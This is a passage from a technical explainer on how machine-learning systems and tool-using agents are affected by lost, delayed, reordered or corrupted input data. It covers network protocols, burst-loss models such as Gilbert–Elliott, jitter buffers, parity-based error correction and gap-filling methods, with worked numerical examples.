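# How machine-learning systems behave when their input data are lost, late or corrupted

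## How data reach a deployed model and what can go wrong on the way

A machine-learning system is software built around a model that learns its behaviour from examples. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, contrast this with conventional cloud software, where developers write the decision logic directly into the source code. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. During training, a program runs examples through the function, such as street photographs with the pedestrians marked, and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Inference is the use of the learned model to compute outputs from new data, normally with the weights fixed.

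Training data usually sit in files that somebody has collected and cleaned. A deployed model gets its data through an input channel, the whole path from a sensor, tool or other program to the model's input. A fault is an unintended loss, delay, reordering, duplication or alteration of data in that channel. Nurminen, Halvari and colleagues give everyday examples in *Software Framework for Data Fault Injection to Test Machine Learning Systems*: sensor readings that drift, network trouble that leaves gaps in measurement series, and text garbled by character recognition. They add that such faults are infrequent, so the training data may contain few examples of them.

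### From the camera to the model

A delivery robot's camera might produce 30 frames a second, one every 33 milliseconds. The robot sends each frame over a mobile network to a server, where a model marks the pedestrians in it.

The sensor turns light into a grid of numbers. Dirt can cover part of the lens, a pixel can stick at full brightness, and poor light adds random speckle. The driver software can also hang and keep sending the same image. Each frame carries a timestamp, and if the clock is wrong, the system can treat an old frame as new.

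The encoder then compresses the video. A raw colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes about 6.2 megabytes, so video at 30 frames per second would need nearly 190 megabytes every second, far too much for the link. Video encoders save most of this by storing many frames only as changes from earlier ones. Damage to one frame therefore spreads to the frames built on it, until the next frame stored whole. An encoder short of computing time may also skip frames.

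Suppose the compressed frame comes to 60 kilobytes. Networks commonly carry packets of up to about 1,500 bytes, so the frame leaves the robot in some 43 pieces. If each piece had a 1% chance of vanishing, independently of the rest, about 35% of frames would reach the server incomplete. (Real losses often come in bursts, runs of consecutive faults, which changes that figure.)

Packets pass through a series of routers. Part of their travel time is constant, such as the time a signal needs to cross each link. The rest varies and comes largely from queues, because a packet's wait at each router depends on how many packets are already there (Morton and Claise, 2009, *Packet Delay Variation Applicability Statement*). A router whose queue is full discards packets. Radio links add more variation when several devices compete for the same channel.

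The server stores arriving packets in a receive buffer, which holds early ones back so that frames leave at an even pace. The receiver discards any packet that arrives after its frame's turn. The decoder then rebuilds the pixels. Some systems also use concealment, which fills each gap with a guess based on whatever surrounds it. Finally, preprocessing shrinks the picture, puts the colour channels in the right order and rescales the brightness values. A mistake here can swap red and blue in every frame without stopping the system. Yu and colleagues list equivalent mistakes for other kinds of data, such as text in the wrong character encoding or an integer where the service needs a string.

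The model receives an array of fixed shape, for instance 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Unless the engineers added an extra input, the array can't indicate that half the picture is a guess or that it is two seconds old. The model will produce an output from any 150,528 numbers, including those of a grey or frozen frame.

### The same route for tool results and messages

A language model produces text in response to text. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and turns some of its output into actions, often calls to tools such as a web search, a database or a weather service. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for requests and results. The result of each call goes into the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next output.

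The links correspond closely to those of the camera. A database query takes the place of the sensor, and a program that writes the rows out as structured text takes the place of the encoder. The network carries that text in packets. The agent's software waits for the whole reply, parses it, truncates it if necessary, and inserts it into the context. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, distinguish six ways a tool call can go wrong: a small mistake in the content, a wrong result in the right form, a result of the wrong type, an error message, a late reply, and no reply at all.

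When several agents work together, one agent's output is another's input. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, trace faults in such systems from the hardware up to the message the receiving agent gets. The lower-level faults include bit errors and broken cables, damaged frames on a local link, packet loss and congestion, and connections that reset or expire. The message itself may arrive late or not at all, or it may be incomplete, repeated, out of order, outdated, changed in meaning, or in breach of the agreed format.

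In video, the next camera frame replaces a bad one within 33 milliseconds, but a bad tool result can stay in the context until the task ends, and it may be the only result of its kind in the task.

### Kinds of fault

| Fault | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Data never arrive, or arrive too late to be of use | One of a frame's 43 packets disappears at a full router |
| Delay | Data take longer than they should | A frame needs 400 milliseconds instead of 40 |
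| Jitter | The delay varies from one packet or message to the next | Four packets take 40, 42, 95 and 41 milliseconds |
| Reordering | Data arrive in a different order from that of sending | "Order cancelled" arrives before "order placed" |
| Duplication | The same item arrives more than once | A repeated reading counts twice in an average |
| Corruption | The content changes on the way | One flipped bit turns 21 degrees into 53 |
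| Noise | Random variation lies on top of the true values | Two photographs of the same dark wall differ pixel by pixel |
| Stale input | Data were correct when produced but no longer describe the present | A tool returns yesterday's price from a cache |

The distinctions between lost, late and corrupted data are partly a matter of convention. In *A One-Way Loss Metric for IP Performance Metrics (IPPM)*, Almes, Kalidindi and colleagues (2016) count a packet as lost if it has not arrived within a chosen waiting time, and they require anyone who reports a loss rate to state how the measurement separated loss from long delay. They note that an audio packet that arrives after it was due to be played "may as well have been lost". They also count a corrupted packet as lost and a duplicated one as received.

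Jitter has two common measures. One is the difference between each packet's delay and the previous packet's, which for the four packets in the table gives +2, +53 and −54 milliseconds. The other is the difference between each packet's delay and the shortest delay, which gives 0, 2, 55 and 1 milliseconds. If the sender spaced those packets 33 milliseconds apart, the third would arrive 161 milliseconds after the first was sent, and the fourth would arrive at 140 milliseconds. Enough jitter therefore reorders packets wherever the path allows one to overtake another.

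Whether a late camera frame is out of date depends on how quickly the scene changes. A frame that arrives two seconds late may still describe an empty car park accurately, but it no longer describes a busy crossing.

### Why TCP delays and UDP leaves gaps

Two protocols, or sets of rules for exchanging data, carry much of the traffic on the internet, and the choice between them largely determines how a lost packet affects the data the receiving program gets. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) gives that program a complete stream of bytes in the right order. It numbers the data to detect losses, adds a checksum (a short number computed from the content) to detect errors, and resends whatever is missing or damaged (Eddy, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*).

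If packet 17 of the robot's frame is lost, packets 18 to 43 may still arrive safely, but TCP must deliver the stream in order, so the receiving program cannot have them until packet 17 has been resent and received. One lost packet therefore delays both its own data and everything sent after it, including the following frames. The delay can be long. *UDP Usage Guidelines* (Eggert, Fairhurst and Shepherd, 2017) notes that before TCP has measured a path, its retransmission timer must start at one second or more. The robot sends 30 frames in one second.

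The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) does much less. Postel (1980) states in *User Datagram Protocol* that UDP guarantees neither delivery nor protection against duplicates. If packet 17 is lost, UDP passes the other 42 to the program without waiting, and part of the frame is missing. Packets may also arrive out of order or twice, and Eggert and colleagues advise programmers to handle packets that arrive up to two minutes late. Live video still often runs over UDP because a damaged frame that arrives on time is more useful than a complete one that arrives too late.

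UDP also has a checksum, though a sender using IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, may switch it off. When the check fails, the receiver normally discards the packet, so corruption becomes loss. The check is weak, and Eggert and colleagues recommend further checks where integrity matters. A variant, UDP-Lite, is designed to deliver partly damaged data to applications that can tolerate them.

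Tool calls over a network commonly use TCP, so an agent is more likely to encounter a long wait or a broken connection than a reply with data missing from the middle. But TCP protects only the bytes the sender gives it, so if a tool reads an outdated value from a cache, TCP delivers that value unchanged. TCP also doesn't by itself check whether the other side is still reachable, which is one way a call can hang with no reply and no error.

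### Faults, errors and failures

Research on dependable computing distinguishes failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

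Faults, errors and failures can spread from one component to the next, because one component's failure is an external fault for any component that depends on it. For example, a bug in the camera's driver is a fault. It can leave a wrong buffer address in memory, which is an error, and the driver may then start repeating one picture, which is a failure. The repeated picture is an external fault for the pedestrian model, which then computes out-of-date positions. Those positions are in turn an external fault for the robot's route planner.

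The sequence can stop at any point. For example, a frozen picture of an empty pavement does no harm while the pavement stays empty. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault can do damage only if the receiving system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one in. Here the vulnerability would be the lack of a check on a frame's age. An engineer can therefore repair the driver or add the check, which also covers frozen pictures with other causes.

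### Explicit and silent faults

An explicit fault comes with a signal that something is wrong, such as an error message, a timeout or a missing-data flag. A silent fault leaves the input well formed and carries no such signal. For example, when a weather tool's thermometer fails, the tool may return "sensor unavailable", and the agent's software can then try again, use another source or stop. The tool may instead go on returning the last reading, 21 degrees, for weeks, in which case nothing prompts the software to respond.

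The same fault can be explicit at one link and silent at the next. For example, a decoder may detect missing packets, fill the gap and pass the picture to the model without flagging the fault. A silent fault can also become explicit, as when a timer expires on a call that has not returned. Detectors can raise false alarms or miss real faults.

Faults in text data can easily go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues point out that a message can remain parseable while its content is incomplete, stale or attached to the wrong request. For example, a test report that lists only 25 of the 40 tests that failed can still be correctly formatted.

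The word "silent" has more than one meaning in the literature. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure silent when the system delivers nothing, and Iannillo and colleagues use "silent drop" for a call that gets no reply. Neither is a silent fault as defined above, because no well-formed input arrives.

### How long a fault lasts

Persistence is how long a fault lasts. A transient fault happens once and clears up without repair, such as a single lost packet. An intermittent fault comes and goes, such as a loose camera cable on a bumpy road, and Iannillo and colleagues describe the periods when it is active as bursts. A permanent fault stays until somebody repairs it, such as a cracked lens or a tool whose access key has expired.

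Whether a retry helps depends on how persistent the fault is. A retry usually gets past a transient fault but only wastes time on a permanent one. If the fault is intermittent, one successful retry is weak evidence that it has gone. All three kinds may be explicit or silent. Permanent silent faults, such as swapped colour channels, can last longest because nothing prompts anyone to look for them.

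### Neighbouring problems

Adversarial inputs are data that an attacker has designed to produce a wrong output, whereas the faults described here are accidental. In ordinary distribution shift, the data arrive intact but conditions differ from those in training, as when a model trained on summer streets receives a clear picture of snow. Snow stuck to the lens is a fault. The distinction is not always clear, and Nurminen and colleagues include simulated snowfall in their fault-injection tool. A bit flip in the weights damages the model itself, so even a perfect input may give a wrong output.

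## Statistical models of loss, delay and bursts

If each packet has an independent 1% chance of being lost, about 35% of the delivery robot's 43-packet frames arrive incomplete. If the same 1% of packets is lost in bursts averaging five packets, only about 9% of frames arrive incomplete, but those frames are missing nearly five packets each on average instead of just over one. The loss rate alone therefore doesn't determine what a video classifier receives. A tester also needs a loss model, which is a rule for choosing which packets are lost, and usually another rule for how late the remaining packets arrive.

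### Independent loss

In the simplest loss model, each packet is lost with probability L, independently of the others. This is the Bernoulli model, though speech and video papers often call it "uniform" or "random" loss. The probability of losing k given consecutive packets is L^k. After each loss, the run of losses continues with probability L, so the mean run is 1/(1 − L) packets long. At 10% loss the mean is 1.11 packets, and most runs are a single packet.

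The uniform loss model needs only one number, and test tools often make it the easiest choice. *Adding Forward Erasure Correction to QUIC* (2018), which tested repair data for an internet transport protocol, had to modify its network emulator, which offered only uniform loss. The paper found that several earlier protocol tests had used uniform losses or short bursts, and it argued for testing longer bursts.

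### Gilbert's good and bad states

The standard model of bursts comes from telephone engineering. Gilbert (1960), in *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel*, modelled lines on which static or switching noise corrupted several binary digits close together. He assumed that the line is always in one of two states, good or bad, and may change state after each digit. Every digit arrives correctly in the good state, while in the bad state each digit arrives correctly with probability h, which Gilbert set to 0.5 in his calculations.

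Packet tests often use a simpler version in which the bad state loses everything. *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019) uses the letter p for the probability of moving from good to bad and r for the probability of moving back (Gilbert's own letters differ):

| State at this packet | Probability that the next is good | Probability that the next is bad |
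|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 − p | p |
| Bad | r | 1 − r |

Over a long period the line must enter the bad state as often as it leaves. If a fraction L of packets meet the bad state, entries happen at a rate of (1 − L)p per packet and exits at a rate of Lr. Setting the two equal gives the long-run, or stationary, loss rate:

L = p / (p + r)

A burst lasts exactly k packets if the line stays bad k − 1 times and then recovers, which has probability (1 − r)^(k−1) × r. The mean burst length is 1/r. A tester who wants a loss rate L and a mean burst of B packets sets r = 1/B and p = Lr/(1 − L).

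For 10% loss in bursts that average 5 packets, r is 0.2 and p is 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.022. Good periods then average 45 packets, so on average 5 of every 50 packets are lost.

L and p are easy to confuse. In this example, entering 0.1 as p and leaving r at 0.2 gives 33% loss instead of 10%. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, reports a conversion problem with a similar effect in a testbed for 3GPP, the body that sets mobile network standards. Network settings labelled 1% and 3% loss produced 2.78% and 6.98%.

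### What the difference means for four frames

Suppose a video classifier reads 30 frames a second in separate groups of four, and the tester applies the loss model to whole frames. With 10% independent loss, all four frames of a group are lost with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Under the two-state model, the first frame is lost with probability 0.1, and each of the next three is lost with probability 0.8 if the frame before it was lost. The probability of losing all four is then 0.1 × 0.8³, or about 0.051, roughly 500 times as high. The classifier would get an entirely empty group every 2.6 seconds on average, compared with every 22 minutes under independent loss.

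| Frames missing from a group of four | Independent loss | Two-state model, mean burst 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.1% |

Both columns average 0.4 missing frames per group. Which loss pattern is harder depends on the classifier. If a single gap spoils its output, independent loss is worse, because it damages 34% of groups and bursts damage only 16%. If the classifier copes well with one missing frame, it will look nearly perfect under independent loss, and the test will provide almost no information about its output when it receives no frames at all.

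### Elliott's extension and the telephone data

Elliott (1963), in *Estimates of Error Rates for Codes on Burst-Noise Channels*, allowed errors in the good state too. The result is the Gilbert–Elliott model, a name that many papers also give to the simpler version. If the good state loses a fraction g of packets and the bad state a fraction b, the overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by the time spent in each state:

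L = g × r/(p + r) + b × p/(p + r)

*Every Packet Counts* (2026), a study of learned image compression, uses this form. In *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), which tests cooperating robots and vehicles, the good state loses 2% of messages and the bad state 95%.

With these extra parameters, "mean burst length" becomes ambiguous. If the bad state lasts 5 packets on average but loses only half of them, each loss is followed by another with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the mean run of losses is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 packets. A reported burst length of 5 could refer to either the bad period or the run of losses.

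Gilbert fitted his model to two circuits, chosen from thousands because they were among the noisiest and so supplied plenty of errors. One was a local call, and a model with independent errors fitted it well. The other ran for more than 500 miles, partly by radio, and fitting its errors required both states of the model. Its bad periods averaged about 29 digits, but only 16% of the digits in them were wrong. Gilbert thought the random timing of bursts was a reasonable assumption, since unrelated clicks and crashes would produce it. His only justification for the distribution of burst lengths was mathematical simplicity.

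Elliott had records of 1,010 test calls and counted the errors in blocks of 31 digits. On one long-distance call, a block was about 35 times as likely to contain 17 errors as to contain one. If errors were independent and occurred at that call's average rate of about 0.2%, 17 would practically never fall in the same block. Seventeen is close to half of 31, which is what Gilbert's model would produce in a block wholly inside a long burst, because it treats each digit there as a coin toss. On another call, most of the damaged blocks had a single error, so one set of parameters could not have described both calls.

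### Packet spacing and sample size

The two-state model measures burst length in packets, but real disturbances last for a period of time. *Exploiting the Path Propagation Time Differences in Multipath Transmission with FEC* (2009) points out that losses on the same path are much burstier when packets are sent every 5 milliseconds than every 100 milliseconds. It therefore uses a continuous-time version of the model, whose parameters are the loss rate and the mean burst duration in seconds.

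Elliott's paper includes a formula for the effect of looking at only every k-th digit. It depends on the quantity 1 − p − r, which *A Neural Vocoder Based Packet Loss Concealment Algorithm* (2022) uses as a measure of burstiness. At zero, the state at one packet carries no information about the next, and the model reduces to independent loss. In the worked example it is 0.78. If a packet disappears, the packet k places later also disappears with probability

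L + (1 − L)(1 − p − r)^k

Suppose the sender in that example transmits a packet every 5 milliseconds, so the mean burst lasts 25 milliseconds. After a loss, the probability that the next packet is also lost is 80%. On the same path, that probability falls to 43% for a sender that transmits every 20 milliseconds and to just under 11% for one that transmits every 100 milliseconds, close to the 10% expected if losses were independent.

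David, DeSimone and colleagues (2019) relied on this effect in *Improving Conversation Quality for VoIP Through Block Erasure Coding*. They accepted that the Gilbert–Elliott model is generally better for a single link, but used independent loss, arguing that packets from one phone call may be too far apart for a burst to hit several of them. Their packets were 20 milliseconds apart, so the argument would fail for the 25-millisecond bursts in the example. Using it therefore requires a measurement of how long bursts last.

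Bursts also make loss rates harder to measure. In 10,000 packets with 10% independent loss, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.3 percentage points. With the bursts in the example, it is about 0.85 points, the same as for only 1,250 independent packets. Chao (1973) showed in *Statistical Properties of Gilbert's Burst Noise Model* that, as a result, a standard test that assumes independence rejects more channels with small error rates than it would if their errors were independent.

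Estimating the model's parameters takes still more data. Gilbert generated 500 digits from known parameters and tried to recover all three from simple counts, but the formulas returned a negative probability. When he fixed h at its true value, he estimated the two transition probabilities as 0.036 and 0.21, compared with true values of 0.03 and 0.25. A few seconds of recorded traffic may contain too few bursts to give better estimates.

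### Delay and reordering

A delay model assigns each packet a travel time. Queues can only add to the fixed part of the delay, so the distribution on a real path has a minimum and often a long right tail. Many testers use a normal distribution anyway, because it requires only a mean and a standard deviation.

Bouazizi's settings give a typical delay and a jitter value for each kind of network, such as 20 and 5 milliseconds for urban 5G. Bouazizi derives some typical delays from a delay budget by subtracting 2.054 standard deviations, so that 98% of normally distributed delays fall within the budget. For example, a budget of 100 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds give a typical delay of about 79.5 milliseconds. Bouazizi cautions that queues and rate limits can still shift the actual percentile.

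The choice of distribution matters most for rare long delays. Suppose a path has a mean delay of 40 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 10. If the delay is normally distributed, about one frame in a billion takes longer than 100 milliseconds, or roughly one a year at 30 frames per second. If the delay is instead a fixed 30 milliseconds plus an exponentially distributed wait that averages 10, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but a frame takes longer than 100 milliseconds about every 37 seconds.

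If the receiver discards every packet that takes longer than 60 milliseconds, it loses 5% of the packets on the exponential path. If the network also drops 1%, the total loss is about 5.9%.

Jitter reorders two consecutive packets when the second packet's delay is shorter than the first's by more than the interval between their sending times. Suppose a tester draws each delay independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Consecutive frames sent 33 milliseconds apart will swap about 0.9% of the time, while consecutive packets sent 1 millisecond apart, as the pieces of one frame might be, will swap 47% of the time. A jitter setting that rarely reorders whole frames can therefore often reorder the packets within each frame.

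Real queues mostly don't reorder packets. A router that forwards packets in order of arrival preserves that order however long they wait, and reordering usually requires parallel paths or a retransmission on one link. Bouazizi reports that drawing jitter separately for each packet introduced reordering in the 3GPP testbed, so a test meant to measure the effect of varying delay may partly measure the effect of reordering. One remedy is to hold each packet until its predecessor has been released, though this changes the delay distribution.

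### Congestion links delay and loss

Most simple set-ups draw loss and delay independently, but in a congested router they have the same cause. If a link carries 1 megabit per second, a full 25,000-byte buffer in front of it takes 200 milliseconds to empty. As the buffer fills, each packet waits longer than the one before, until the delay approaches 200 milliseconds and the router starts to discard packets. The packets on either side of a loss are therefore among the most delayed. A robot that receives pictures over this link gets steadily older ones before some go missing. If the tester draws loss and delay independently, the pictures around a gap are mostly fresh, which is an easier problem than the robot would face in real congestion.

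Senders also react to loss. *L, Q, R, and T* (2021) compares ways to measure loss from marks in packet headers, varying the mean burst size at a fixed loss rate of 1%. It notes that real traffic under congestion control would not keep a steady sending rate when losses appear. A video sender, for example, might lower its picture quality. Some of the degradation would then reach the classifier as blur, which a fixed loss model applied to a fixed stream can't reproduce.

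### Additive noise

Loss and delay affect whether and when data arrive, while noise affects their values. In Gilbert's model, the line adds a noise digit to each binary digit sent, flipping it when the noise digit is 1. For a quantity such as temperature or brightness, the usual model adds a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the true temperature is 21 degrees and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 95% of readings fall between 20 and 22.

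The assumption of independence matters here too. The average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.05 degrees if the errors are independent, but about 0.14 degrees if each error has a correlation of 0.78 with the previous one and the correlation fades at the same rate as in the burst example. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant offset at all. The simple model also omits stuck sensors and the way camera noise changes with light level.

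### Recorded traces

Instead of using a formula, a tester can take a trace, which records which packets arrived on a real network and sometimes when they arrived, and apply the same pattern to new data. A trace preserves the actual burst lengths and, if it includes arrival times, the relationship between delay and loss.

In an early comparison of this kind, Elliott estimated how often a corrupted block would pass its error check, a silent fault. His estimate used only the number of errors per block and averaged over their possible positions. He then rebuilt the exact error sequences from the telephone records and ran the check on them. The estimate was good for the average over the telephone network but poor for individual calls. Overall, it gave 2.8 undetected errors per 100 million blocks, compared with 3.5 in the replay. But only 10 of the 1,010 calls had any undetected errors, and on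 those calls the ratio between the two figures ranged from 0.83 to 24.8.

A trace represents only the place and time of its recording, and it reflects the original sender's packet size and rate. If a new sender would have slowed down, the trace can't show how the losses would have changed. A tester also can't lengthen the bursts in a trace while holding everything else constant, which is easy with a formula.

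Speech researchers can use a public set of packet-loss traces from a 2022 Microsoft competition on concealing lost audio. *Self-Supervised Test-Time Tuning for Packet Loss Concealment* (2026) uses a selection of these traces with loss rates from 0% to 70.5% and bursts of 1 to 28 frames. In a two-state model with a mean burst of 5 frames, about one burst in 400 would reach 28 frames. The study repeats the traces to cover its audio files, so some bursts may recur. For another set of experiments, it generates losses at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

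### Speech tests with more than one loss model

Recent speech studies test systems under both independent and bursty loss, and the results can differ. In *Large Speech Model Enabled Semantic Communication*, Tian, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a system that fills in missing pieces of compressed speech. They trained it with independent loss because this was more efficient, then tested it with both independent and Gilbert–Elliott loss, at average rates up to 30%. Under independent loss, the system scored higher than the comparison codecs on VisQOL, a computed measure of similarity to the original sound. Under Gilbert–Elliott loss, the higher-bitrate version kept its lead on VisQOL only when average loss was below 20%, which they attribute to the system's reliance on earlier packets alone. On a second measure, which predicts listeners' ratings, the system stayed ahead under both kinds of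 loss.

In *Error-Resilient Semantic Communication for Speech Transmission over Packet-Loss Networks*, Han, Dai and colleagues (2025) used independent loss, a three-state model, the competition traces and a simulated radio channel. They also varied the burst length while holding average loss at 10%. For that test they reported the quality score that the worst tenth of speech segments fell below, because a few ruined segments have little effect on an average.

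A single burst setting does not cover the range of loss patterns. In the main video test in *ScalablePromptus* (2026), the channel switched from good to bad with probability 0.1 at each step and back with probability 0.3, so it was bad a quarter of the time, for 3.3 steps on average. *ScalablePromptus* then repeated the comparison with four settings, from occasional isolated losses to a channel that was bad most of the time, and the new method outperformed its predecessor in all four.

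*UniPASE* (2026) shows why speech testers need to report burst length alongside the loss rate. It grouped damaged recordings by the share of packets lost and by the longest burst. A high share of lost packets mainly reduced sound quality, which the system could usually restore. Long bursts mainly damaged the words, raising the word error rate to 32.81%. Some gaps lasted more than a second, long enough to remove several words.

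## What the receiver hands the model when data are missing or late

A pedestrian detector that takes 150,528 numbers as input can't run on 100,000 when part of a frame is missing. The receiving software has to fill the gaps, wait for the missing data or skip the frame, so two systems that lose the same packets can give their models very different inputs.

Suppose a sensor reports a pedestrian's position ten times a second. The pedestrian moves steadily at 2 metres per second, and the network loses the third and fourth of five readings.

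| What the receiver does | What the model gets (metres) |
|---|---|
| Waits for retransmission | 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, with the last three late |
| Repeats the last value | 4.0, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2, 4.8 |
| Fills with zeros | 4.0, 4.2, 0, 0, 4.8 |
| Interpolates | 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, once the fifth reading has arrived |
| Uses a trained network's guess | 4.0, 4.2, perhaps 4.4 and 4.5, then 4.8 |
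| Fills with zeros and adds a mask | 4.0, 4.2, 0, 0, 4.8 and 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 |

If the receiver repeats the last reading, the pedestrian appears to stop and then jump forward at 6 metres per second. If it fills the gap with zeros, the pedestrian appears to leap back more than 4 metres and return. Interpolation gives the right answer here only because the speed was constant. The mask in the last row is a second list of numbers, with 1 for a real reading and 0 for a gap.

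### How the receiver detects a fault

The software has to detect a gap before it can fill or mark it. A checksum detects only changes that happen after the sender computes it, so it can't detect a wrong sensor reading, an outdated value or a missing packet.

Live audio and video often use the Real-time Transport Protocol (RTP). *RFC 3550* (Schulzrinne, 2003), which specifies RTP, puts a sequence number and a timestamp in every packet. The sequence number rises by one with each packet sent, so if 18 follows 16, packet 17 is lost or late. The receiver can also detect duplicates because their numbers repeat. But if the stream stops after packet 16, no later number arrives to show the gap, so the receiver needs a timer to detect it. The numbering also starts again after 65,536 packets, which takes the delivery robot about 51 seconds. After a longer outage, the receiver can't tell from the sequence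 number how many packets are missing.

The timestamp records when the sender sampled the data. Together with the sequence number, it lets the receiver distinguish lost data from data the sender chose not to send. In Schulzrinne's example, an audio program reads blocks of 160 samples, and the timestamp rises by 160 per block even if the program drops a silent block. If the timestamp rises by 320 and the sequence number rises by one, the sender skipped a silent block. If the sequence number rises by two, a packet is missing.

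A freshness limit rejects data above a certain age. RTP timestamps alone don't give that age, because each stream's timestamps start from a random value. Separate, less frequent messages link the timestamps to a shared clock. If the receiver's clock is 200 milliseconds slow, a frame that is 300 milliseconds old appears to be 100 milliseconds old and passes a 160-millisecond limit. If the clock is 200 milliseconds fast, every frame is rejected because even a new one appears to be at least 200 milliseconds old.

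*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) describes a design in which the controlled machine timestamps each observation using its own clock, and the remote controller copies that timestamp into its reply. The machine can then measure the whole round trip without comparing two clocks. The machine discards replies that arrive out of order or later than the controller planned for, and includes the measured delay in its next observation.

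None of these checks would catch a camera driver that keeps sending the same image, because each copy gets a new sequence number, a current timestamp and a valid checksum. A tool that attaches today's date to yesterday's price causes the same problem. Detecting such faults requires checking the content. For example, sensor noise makes two raw camera frames very unlikely to be identical, so an exact repeat is suspicious. This check is less reliable after compression, which can make successive pictures of a still scene identical.

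### Waiting for late data

The server's receive buffer, usually called a jitter buffer, releases each frame at a deadline, a fixed time after its capture.

Suppose each frame fits in one packet, and delays follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 40. A deadline of 120 milliseconds is one standard deviation above the mean, so the buffer discards about 16% of packets. A deadline of 160 milliseconds is two standard deviations above the mean and cuts the discards to about 2.3%. (The same distribution gives 2.3% of packets a negative delay, which a simulator has to remove.)

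The longer deadline makes every picture older. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.7 metres in 120 milliseconds and 2.2 metres in 160. The better choice depends on what the model needs:

| | 120 ms deadline | 160 ms deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Packets discarded as late | 16% | 2.3% |
| Groups of four frames that are complete | 50% | 91% |
| Average age of the picture if the receiver repeats the last frame | 126 ms | 161 ms |

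The last two rows assume 30 frames per second and independent delays. A video classifier that needs four consecutive frames would do better with the longer deadline. A detector that processes one frame at a time would get more recent frames with the shorter one, even counting repeated frames. On a congested network, consecutive frames tend to be late, so the shorter deadline would sometimes leave the detector with the same frame for much longer.

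Retransmission takes longer still. If every trip takes 80 milliseconds, the receiver detects the gap when the next frame arrives, 113 milliseconds after the missing frame was captured. Its request reaches the sender at 193 milliseconds and the new copy arrives at 273, too late for either deadline. Han and colleagues rule out retransmission for live speech because of this delay. An agent that needs a database result can usually wait that long.

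When a receiver waits for missing or late data, the model eventually gets it intact, but several frames may arrive almost at once. Software that treats arrival times as capture times will then calculate speeds that are far too high.

### Rebuilding lost packets from parity

*A Survey of Packet Loss Recovery Techniques for Streaming Audio* (Perkins, Hodson and Hardman, 1998) divides loss recovery into methods that involve the sender and methods that the receiver applies alone. Forward error correction is in the first group. The sender transmits extra packets that the receiver can use to rebuild lost ones without asking for another copy.

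The simplest version adds one parity packet to every four data packets. Each bit of the parity packet is 0 if an even number of the four data packets have a 1 in that position, and 1 if an odd number do. If one data packet goes missing, the receiver can work out its bits from the other three and the parity packet, but not if any of those is missing too.

With 10% independent loss, a data packet stays missing if it is lost and at least one of the other four packets is lost too. The residual loss is

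0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4%

Parity recovers far less under the two-state burst model from the previous section, with 10% loss and a mean burst of five packets. The receiver can recover a lost packet only if it is the sole loss in its block. If the first packet is lost, the next one arrives with probability 0.2 and the remaining three then all arrive with probability 0.978³, so the chance of recovery is about 0.19. If one of the other three data packets is lost, the packets on both sides of it must arrive, each with probability 0.2, and so must the remaining two. The chance of recovery is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.978², or about 0.04. Averaged over the four positions, parity recovers only about 7.5% of lost data packets. The sender transmits 25% more packets to reduce loss from 10% to about 9.2%.

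The usual remedy is interleaving, which spreads each block out so that one burst damages several blocks slightly. *RTP Payload Format for 1-D Interleaved Parity Forward Error Correction (FEC)* (Begen, 2010) defines a packet format for this method. If the sender transmits 40 data packets followed by ten parity packets, each covering every tenth data packet, residual loss in the example falls to about 4.2%. The receiver may have to wait 40 packet intervals to rebuild a packet. That is about 31 milliseconds for the delivery robot, which sends 43 packets per frame, but 800 milliseconds for a phone call that sends one packet every 20 milliseconds.

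Larger blocks with more parity also work well against independent loss. David and colleagues found that three parity packets for every ten voice packets reduced 10% loss to 1.1%. That left fewer gaps to fill, but the remaining losses came in runs about 1.4 times as long as they would be if losses at that rate were independent, because a block fails only when it loses many packets. Recovery also made delays uneven, and smoothing them out took at least 2(N − 1) packet intervals for a block of N voice packets, or 360 milliseconds for ten packets sent 20 milliseconds apart.

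### Filling the gap

Repeating the last value takes little computation and works well when the data barely change. But the repeated value looks like any other input, so a model that receives only the current input cannot detect the repeat.

Zeros are just as easy to fill in, but their meaning depends on where the software inserts them. In a raw picture, zero is black. Many image models first subtract the average brightness of the training pictures, and a zero inserted after that step is a medium grey. In temperature data, zero may be a plausible reading.

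Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the readings on either side of the gap, so a live system has to wait for the second one. *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025) found that this simple method could compete with large pretrained models when the gaps were isolated points, even with 50% to 70% of the points missing. The pretrained models coped better with long gaps. (Imputation is the usual word for concealment in work on time series and tables.)

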